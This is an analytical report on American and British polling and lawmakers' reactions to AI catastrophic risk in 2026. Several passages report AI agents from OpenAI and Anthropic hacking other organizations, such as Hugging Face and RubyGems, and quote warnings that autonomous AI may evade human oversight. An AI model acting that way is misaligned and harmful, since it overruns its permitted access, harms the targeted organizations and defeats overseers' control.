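The best recent figures by party come from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, on September 24–28. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Republican legislator who wants to slow AI down therefore has the support of about half of her party's voters, even though Trump disagrees.

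### Support for rules, a pause and a ban

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to an October survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents.

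Support for AI rules stays high when a question mentions that they could slow development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A Gallup survey in spring 2025, for a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, found that 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if progress was slower. But "independent safety standards" could mean almost anything from a yearly audit to a federal license, so supporters of very different bills can all cite the 86% figure.

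Support for a pause depends heavily on what else people can choose. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Earlier that month, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), an article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, reported 68% support for a proposal that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence.

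The gap of 38 percentage points is more likely to come from the questions than from the fact that one poll covered adults and the other voters. People who wanted AI to slow down could say so in the Quinnipiac poll, whereas people asked about a bill have to take a side. Both results could be accurate, since support for the bill would reach 68% if it came from everyone who chose "stop" and about four-fifths of those who chose "slow down". As with the polls on SB 1047, campaigners can get the answer they want by choosing which question to ask.

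The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that 64% of 2,000 adults polled thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This total combines supporters of a conditional pause with supporters of a permanent ban, so it doesn't measure support for either position alone.

Most people seem to want AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. Wiener held almost exactly this position that month.

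### Catastrophe compared with jobs, children and electricity bills

Loss of control seems to be a mainstream worry among voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China, although Republican leaders usually cite China when they oppose a pause.

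But human control is an easy goal to endorse, and people may understand it differently. Some may think of a rogue superintelligence, and others of a computer that denies their insurance claim.

Navigator asked people to choose their two biggest concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44%, ahead of the economy and society, with 35% each. But the safety category combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so someone worried about phone scams counts the same as someone worried about extinction. Concern about children is just as hard to isolate, because the society category combined students' skills with fake content and dependence on AI.

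Polls about a single worry don't establish the ranking either. In January 2026 the Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), an advocacy group, asked 1,800 voters whether they agreed with the statement "I'm concerned that AI could negatively impact manufacturing jobs". Overall, 69% agreed, including 70% of each party's voters. That is close to the 73% Quinnipiac found for concern about human survival. The group's wording probably encouraged agreement, since it asked people to endorse a stated worry.

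These percentages don't measure how easily an issue fits into a campaign. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* explains that many people link data centers to higher electricity bills, so candidates could make data centers part of a campaign about the cost of living. A warning about engineered viruses is much harder to fit into that campaign.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

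Salience is the hardest of the three to measure, and estimates for the 2026 election range from 1% to more than half of voters. The low estimate comes from a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The high estimate comes from exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

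The difference comes mostly from how many issues each poll lets a person name. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) allowed two choices from a list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion article, include several polls from the last month of the campaign.

| What people could answer | AI or data centers | For comparison | Poll |
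|---|---|---|---|
| What drove their vote | AI, 1% | AI came last | Cygnal, after the election (Mills) |
| Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% | Cost of living came first | NBC News, October 2026 (Reason) |
| First or second most important issue | AI, 4% | Cost of living, 46% | Puck, June 2026 |
| Five priorities for the president and Congress | AI, 21% | Cost of living, 61% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
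| Extremely important to their vote for Congress | Data center construction, 30% | Iran, 47% | Gallup, registered voters, October 1–19, 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| Among the most important issues in their vote | AI, 35% | The economy, 85% | AP-NORC, 1,119 adults, October 8–12, 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| A major factor in their vote | Data centers, more than half | Not the most crucial issue | Exit polls, November 2026 (CBS News) |

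Questions that make people choose among issues are a better guide to whether AI could change a vote than questions that let them call everything important, which measure something closer to concern. When people have to choose, between 1% and 4% choose AI. Similarly, only 6% of the senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues.

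### The AI complaint that reached the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side against development won 40 of them. By Mills's count, voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centers and other developments.

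Ohio had 21 of the measures. Piqua and Urbana were among the towns that banned data centers outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The opposition was bipartisan. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way.

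Voters worried about electricity, water, land and noise, Trapnell reports. National polls had shown widespread opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report from May, found that seven in ten adults opposed having an AI data center nearby, and that 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. A Quinnipiac poll in September put opposition at 72%.

None of the stated complaints is about extinction. A voter in Piqua who wants a quieter town can be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere, but the risk of a model escaping human control is the same wherever the servers are. The measures were held where people had already organized around the issue, so they are not a national sample. Voters could also oppose a data center without giving up anything else they wanted from a candidate, so the 40 victories show which side people were on but very little about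 how much the issue would affect their choice of candidate.

The votes may still reflect some wider fear of AI. Persily thought general anxiety about the technology affected how people saw data centers. Buchanan heard focus group participants call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. These remarks suggest distrust of technology companies more than fear of a catastrophe, and a legislator who took the ballot results as support for a ban on superintelligence would be guessing.

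### Why concern brings legislators little reward

A champion can expect to gain little from voters who decide on AI alone. If they make up 3% of the electorate and four out of five of them want stricter rules, she gets 2.4% of the total vote and her opponent gets 0.6%, which improves her margin by at most 1.8 percentage points. The real gain is smaller, because many of these people would have voted for her anyway. It disappears if her opponent also wants stricter rules, as Lasher did when he ran against Bores.

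Party loyalty also limits how many votes a legislator can gain from the issue. In the exit polls, most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Neither party has a clear lead in trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. This could help a legislator with a strong record, but she would first have to convince people who doubt that anyone in Washington will act.

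Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. This may be because campaigns used the theme mostly in difficult races. Reason suggests that the theme stopped working once Republicans also turned against data centers.

A further problem is that voters can't see a disaster that was prevented. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. It combined county records of disaster damage, federal spending and votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party gained votes in counties that received more money, after accounting for other influences such as the damage itself.

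The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after a disaster. It gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness, such as work to protect buildings before a flood or storm. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. A politician who wants votes therefore has reason to fund relief after a disaster rather than preparedness before it.

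The comparison with AI is imperfect because the study covers presidents and federal grants, and most voters had probably never heard of the preparedness projects, whereas a legislator can put her name on a bill and advertise it. But if voters give no credit for preparing for floods, which they know from experience, a legislator can hardly count on credit for preparing for a danger that many people have only read about. The study also helps explain why a champion of AI limits may prefer to talk about scams and electricity bills.

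### Whether a crisis can make AI matter more

AI risk may not remain a low priority for voters. A visible crisis or a warning from someone voters trust can make an issue urgent within weeks, and data centers became a national issue in about a year. By September 2026, the Hugging Face hack had created a crisis over AI, and employees of AI companies had issued public warnings.

The best test of how much voters prioritize AI is Navigator's repeated question about the top five priorities for the president and Congress. In December 2025, 7% of Americans included AI, and by August 2026, after the hack, only 11% did. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) reports 16% in mid-September, and the figure reached 21% in early October. No other issue Navigator tested gained as much that year.

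People's basic opinion of AI moved much less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In Navigator's surveys, support for more regulation rose six percentage points between December and October. The events of the summer and autumn seem to have made the issue more urgent for some people who already worried about AI, without making many others worry.

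By the strictest measures, AI's importance to voters changed little, if at all. In Puck's June poll, 1% chose AI as their top issue, and Cygnal also found 1% after the election. The figure for data centers in NBC's October poll was slightly higher, at 3%, but the pollsters asked different questions.

The source of a warning may matter too. In the October Navigator survey, 48% of people said they would trust independent experts to regulate AI, more than chose any other group. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. So scientists and employees who speak against their own companies may persuade more people than chief executives do, but neither poll tested whether warnings from any of them change votes.

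The warnings also came during an election campaign full of arguments about data centers, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise in Navigator's figures came from fear of catastrophe. But at 21%, AI was level with crime and taxes, two issues that legislators regularly build campaigns around.

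## What studies of legislators show about catastrophic framing

Most legislators who answer surveys want AI regulation, as most voters do. Researchers know much less about how legislators react to warnings of catastrophe. The main experiment on legislators and AI policy included no such warnings, and most counts of what legislators say or enact don't measure their reactions to them. The most direct evidence comes from advocates, especially ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence and has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on the risk of human extinction.

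### An email experiment on state legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random. The messages told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, for comparison, gave only background on the think tank. They also stressed either economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. One story was about US-China rivalry, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

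The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link in the email, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised this engagement by 28% compared with the background message, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the background message, between 13 and 14 would have responded to a story. The researchers treat expert information and stories as equally effective. Ethical and economic messages also did equally well, in both parties.

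A click on a fact sheet is weak evidence of support. It takes a second, carries no political risk and may come from a member of staff, and an opponent of regulation has as much reason to read the fact sheet as a supporter does. In a test of state legislators' support for childcare policies, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can even backfire. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes trials on substance use in which stories about the sender's own experience or motives raised clicks, while stories about someone else did not.

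None of the six AI messages warned of mass death or loss of control, and the researchers sent them a year before ChatGPT came out. The experiment therefore can't show whether catastrophic framing attracts legislators or puts them off. Repeating it with a catastrophic message would be cheap, and could also measure support for a bill, as Zelizer (2018) did in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending proposals.

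### Surveys of state and local officials

Schiff and Schiff also invited state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted looser government oversight.

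Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. But the officials' most common fears for the coming decades were about surveillance and misinformation, and they answered "don't know" to questions about war at some of the highest rates in the survey.

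In both surveys, the parties disagreed more about remedies than about dangers. So a champion who convinces a Republican colleague that frontier AI is dangerous may still not get his vote for licensing.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022. One, in Idaho, covered software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. When they met resistance, they argued for transparency instead, dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and won a unanimous vote. The researchers conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen one they already fight over.

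Catastrophic risk looks like a new problem of this kind, which should make it easier to discuss across party lines than racial bias. The near-unanimous vote for the RAISE Act in the New York Senate fits this. But the researchers also found that agreement weakened when bills moved from disclosure to stronger rules. The stronger limits on frontier AI all require formal regulation, which most Republicans in the survey did not want.

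### What legislators talk about and what they enact

Several researchers have classified legislators' words or laws in bulk. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for speeches in national parliaments about AI and work. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the transcripts of Blumenthal's subcommittee hearings. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online forum post, used one language model to look up every member of Congress and another to score the results. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers laws rather than speech, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers laws, standards and other official documents.

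| Analysis | Material and period | Coding | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chueri and Törnberg | 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments, 2023–2026 | Language model, with validation | Of proposed responses to AI at work, 55.2% were support and investment, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation |
| Leach | Six US Senate hearings, 2023–2024 | One researcher, statement by statement | Three common themes: great benefits, inevitability and national competition; no shares |
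| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Public statements by all members of Congress, including some from 2025 | Two language models | About 20 members took AGI seriously; 151 had said nothing substantial about AI |
| ETO | 147 AI provisions enacted by Congress, January 2020 to March 2025 | Tags in the AGORA archive | Mostly studies and government support, with very few requirements for AI systems |
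| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 1,000 governance documents, mostly American, up to March 2026 | Language model, with spot checks | Security, reliability, privacy and transparency were among the risks covered most |

None of these analyses compares mentions of catastrophe with mentions of innovation, China, jobs and child safety, so they don't show what share of the debate it takes up, though they suggest the share is small. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of all parliamentary speeches even in 2026, and jobs are a much more familiar subject than extinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* lists risks from interactions between AI agents among the five risks that the fewest documents cover. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face hack a few months after the map's data ends.

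Chueri and Törnberg found that conservative and radical-right parties mostly promote AI, while the radical left most clearly supports restrictions. Hawley is unusual among conservatives in this respect. Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, even after the researchers accounted for party family, country and year. Being in government may be another reason, besides Trump's views, why few Republicans wanted to warn about AI in 2026.

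A legislator can take advanced AI seriously without wanting to limit it. The forum post names 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously, and describes seven of them as focused only or mostly on the race with China. Six of the seven are Republicans. The seventh, Elissa Slotkin, was calling for a halt to advanced AI development by December 2026. Her change suggests that a legislator focused on the race may be easier to win over than one who has never thought about advanced AI. The post warns that its scores are noisy, and a legislator's public statements can be a poor guide to what she believes.

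Leach's evidence is richer but more selective, because she chose the quotations to illustrate industry influence. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. Leach goes too far in concluding that he was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI down, since he and Hawley proposed a licensing system less than two months later.

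The witnesses also influence what legislators discuss. The commentator thezvi noticed almost no mention of catastrophic risk at a Senate hearing where Ted Cruz argued for light regulation (*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). But at a House hearing in June 2025, a witness testified about superintelligence, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" (Transformer, *Washington is waking up to AGI*). House members who held an open discussion in April 2026 raised existential fears along with sexual deepfakes and federal workers' use of chatbots, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

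### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

ControlAI raises extinction directly with lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She had doubled the number of meetings by the time of a follow-up post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI's staff explain the danger and then ask the lawmaker to support binding regulation publicly, according to *How Effective is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*, an assessment on an effective altruism forum.

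By December 2025, more than 100 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign, including a former AI minister and a former defense secretary, according to California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 125 in July. ControlAI's page about its British work reports more than 150 briefings and more than 100 supporters. If every supporter had a briefing first, about two in three of the lawmakers it briefed signed up, which is a high rate for such an alarming claim.

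But these figures come from an advocacy group that depends on showing results, so it has little reason to publicize meetings that went badly. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction risk are also likely to be more open to the idea than those who decline. Some supporters had wanted stricter rules for years. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat on ControlAI's list, called the government's plans "toothless exhortation" in a 2023 debate quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

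Lawmakers also heard warnings from sources other than ControlAI. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Such a warning may have persuaded some lawmakers more than ControlAI did. The group could have measured its influence by inviting lawmakers in random order and comparing those it had briefed with those it had not yet briefed.

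In Britain, as in the United States, far fewer lawmakers have done more than sign. According to the forum assessment, 11 MPs from three parties cosponsored an amendment to give the government binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

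### How much American money explains

British law caps what candidates, parties and outside groups can spend on elections, so nobody could lawfully spend $8 million against one MP, as Think Big did against Bores. Members of the House of Lords are not elected. If fear of campaign spending were the main reason legislators stay silent about catastrophic risk, we would expect many British lawmakers to have raised it unprompted. A few did, but in December 2025 the head of ControlAI, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers still had not heard of superintelligence and its dangers. American campaign spending is therefore not needed to explain why most legislators ignored the subject.

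Money could still matter once a legislator understands the issue and has to decide whether to lead on it. But there is little sign of a large difference between Britain and the US. ControlAI's 125 supporters are about 7% of the roughly 1,700 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures, and the 26 founders of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are 6% of the US House. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the caucus has a milder purpose than ControlAI's campaign and launched after the Hugging Face hack and the public warnings of September 2026.

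Britain also differs in ways unrelated to money. The government controls most of Parliament's time, so an ordinary member's signature doesn't commit anyone to passing a law. British lawmakers don't need Trump's endorsement either. A fairer comparison would be between MPs and House members who had received the same briefing and the same request.

### Proposed reasons for silence

Fear of hostile spending is only one explanation for why so few legislators take up catastrophic risk. Researchers and advocates have suggested others, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality.

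Unfamiliarity with AI is the best-supported explanation. The email experiment is evidence that information gets legislators' attention, though not that it leads to bills. The other evidence is correlational. Offices in states with no AI laws responded more to the emails, and 52% of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Three of the members of Congress most concerned with AI safety, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, have technical training, according to the forum post.

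The evidence on small staffs is correlational too. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more with the emails, but the researchers randomized only the messages. Better-resourced legislatures also tend to be in large states, which may have other reasons to care about AI. In the podcast *Making AI policy*, Grossmann reports similar research by Chinnu Parinandi, who found that a state's institutional capacity affects where and how AI policies appear.

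Expert disagreement may discourage legislators, but the evidence is at best a correlation, drawn from a comparison of two Colorado laws. Six academics testified on a 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition, all in favor, and it passed with Republican votes. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about AI in insurance, which passed on party lines. The bills dealt with different subjects, so the academics' testimony may not explain why the votes differed. In the survey, though, both parties ranked academics second among the groups to listen to on AI's social and ethical effects. Academics gave Schumer's forum conflicting advice about extinction.

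The studies of legislators offer only anecdotal evidence on the effect of short electoral horizons, such as Romney's willingness to lead after he had decided to retire. The research on disaster spending is correlational and concerns voters. ControlAI's list of supporters would allow a simple test. If elections discourage lawmakers from signing, members of the House of Lords should sign more often than MPs who have had the same briefing.

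The evidence that legislators fear ridicule is also anecdotal. Some who speak out seem to expect ridicule. Sanders said the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought, and Blumenthal insisted that the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". These remarks come only from legislators who spoke despite any embarrassment.

The evidence that AI bills are held back by the lack of a committee with clear responsibility for AI is mostly anecdotal, and some of it points the other way. Jacobson and colleagues found that early AI bills benefited from not belonging to an obvious policy area, because sponsors could attach them to whichever area was least divisive. Arizona's House created one of the country's first permanent AI committees in January 2026, according to stateoftheartgov's *A State of the Art Welcome*. The committee is too new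 to show whether having one leads to more bills on frontier AI.

Legislators may also misjudge public opinion, but there is no direct evidence of this for AI. Neither survey of officials asked them to estimate what their constituents thought. Legislators who assume that few people base their vote on AI are probably right.

A final explanation, again anecdotal, is that some legislators think nobody can stop AI. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off not discovering it, but that "the cat's out of the bag and it is definitely a race". Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, told a 2023 hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. This belief is a reason to oppose a pause, but not to oppose safety plans or testing. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has used the genie image too.

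## How lawmakers responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, including some who rarely joined debates over AI rules, though very few asked for a pause. The change was fast enough to allow a rough test of why most members had said so little before.

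### Who had spoken before September

The best baseline is the count in *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on January 16, 2026. It names 14 members of Congress who took AGI seriously and had expressed at least some concern about safety, excluding those who talked mostly about the race with China. The 14 were nine Democrats, four Republicans and Bernie Sanders, and they made up less than 3% of Congress.

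Even that figure overstates how many had warned of extinction or loss of control. Chris Murphy, for example, was more concerned about lost jobs, and Republican Mike Rounds about civilian AI with military uses. A few members had been blunt, including Ted Lieu, who had said AI could "destroy the world, literally". At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said no country's AI should be released "until we know it's safe", as Transformer reported.

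In June 2026, three months before Coxon's warning, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* used members' statements and bills to sort 256 of them by their attitudes to AI in general. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical of AI, and nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive about it. But when the reporter asked members to check their category, anxious Democratic staffers called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group.

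Democrats also disagreed about what to do. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), a February opinion article from his office, that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century.

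Concern in Congress was already growing before Coxon spoke. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company considered too powerful to release publicly, got Congress's attention in the spring. In a letter from Representative Greg Casar's office on August 10, Casar and other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson for hearings on the cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to detect three such attacks and warned of "a much larger catastrophe". Simply comparing concern in January with concern in September would therefore overstate Coxon's effect, because the hacks had already caused some of the alarm.

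### Coxon's warning and the days after it

Coxon had worked on AI for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. In his post on X, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. In an interview for WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), he said the most frightening possibility was that AI would be used to make itself more intelligent.

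Current Anthropic employees then supported him. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, called him "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that extinction could happen within a few years.

On September 11, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they hacked Hugging Face. That weekend, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. These events may have kept the subject in the news, but they came too late to cause the first reactions in Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described those reactions early on September 11.

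### What members asked for

Solender's report included dozens of members, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found the reaction broader than after earlier warnings from AI company employees. Together, the two reports name 15 members who called for action: ten Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders. Nine of the 15 were not on the January list. Reporters tend to name prominent members, so the sample is not representative, but it suggests that the warning reached well beyond the members who already cared.

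The table adds members whom other reports named over the following days. Some of them were repeating proposals they had made before Coxon's post.

| Request or proposal | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent action or new rules, without a specific limit | Johnny Olszewski, Joe Morelle, Greg Landsman, Patty Murray, Chris Murphy, Mark Kelly | Anna Paulina Luna |
| A select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego | None |
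| Federal or independent testing | Richard Blumenthal, Maria Cantwell | Josh Hawley |
| A law on catastrophic risks | Amy Klobuchar | Ted Cruz, John Thune |
| An off switch | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran |
| A slower pace of development | Hakeem Jeffries | None |
| A pause and a ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | None |

Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like". The request was urgent, but it would not have committed her to any particular rule. Moran had sponsored the off-switch bill with Lieu, but responded to the warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

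Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, went further than the other party leaders. He told ABC on September 13 that Congress should act now to "slow down the pace of development" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), and pointed out that the companies' own chief executives had accepted the need to slow down. He did not say what law would slow development. His position was close to the most popular answer in the Quinnipiac poll later that month.

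Sanders and Casar were the only members in these reports who asked for a pause. They announced their bill on September 3, five days before Coxon's post, so his warning can't have prompted their position. It may have brought them attention, but they do not seem to have gained a prominent new supporter in the first two weeks.

A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. In their appeal, quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, they acknowledged that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but they agreed that Congress must act.

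None of this required a vote, and neither chamber voted on a limit on frontier AI before the election. A commenter on the January count, who had recently started working in politics, noted that a member can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Johnson planned a House vote only on a narrow data center bill. Senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15. An advocate quoted by Common Dreams said that the Senate Commerce Committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and that its top priority was a bill on college sports.

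It is also unclear how many members now believe that AI could cause extinction, because members can ask for rules without believing it. The code for the January count is public, and rerunning it with the same questions would cost about $300 and give a much better figure than "dozens".

### Trump and Johnson's objections

On September 14, Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

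Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, disagreed with the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Like Romney in 2024, he was retiring and had no primary to fear. Trump's claim about existing powers also does not account for Lieu's complaint that officials had no suitable tool when they worried about Anthropic's models in June. Two weeks after Trump's post, the White House announced the AI executives' voluntary safety commitment, which fits badly with his calling the danger a hoax.

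Johnson took a more moderate position. He thought talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should". But a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to the others, and competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. For that reason, Amodei suggested in his essay letting the largest AI companies coordinate a slowdown. The self-regulation Johnson wanted might therefore need help from the government.

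### The suspicion that the companies profit from alarm

Several Republican senators suspected that the warnings served the AI companies' commercial interests. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on September 23, Cruz complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning that the companies wanted government rules to protect them from competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation really wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

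Trump and Cruz were suspicious for nearly opposite reasons. Trump thought strong rules would ruin the companies, while Cruz thought rules would lock in their dominance. Each could be right about a different law, but a law strict enough to bankrupt Anthropic would not protect it. Cruz also didn't reject all regulation. In the week of Coxon's post, he had said on television that he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks".

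Critics on the left were suspicious too. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (The American Prospect), Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to slow down because they are spending so much money. Wimbish and Dayen see Amodei's call for coordination as a step toward a cartel. They also think that mass panic leads to bad policy and that the government should use existing laws.

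The financial argument plausibly explains what executives want, though a company can also profit from a warning that is true. A company that spends heavily to keep up with competitors would save money if everyone slowed down together. Altman's decision fits the argument less well, because a company short of cash would normally want to sell shares sooner, unless it expected a poor price. The argument also doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his shares and accused his former employers. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic, so their motives are harder to judge.

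Wimbish and Dayen are partly right to prefer existing laws, since hacking is already a crime. But those laws mostly punish harm after it happens, and according to California officials, even SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack.

### A senior Democrat's doubts

Some Democrats were also unconvinced. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

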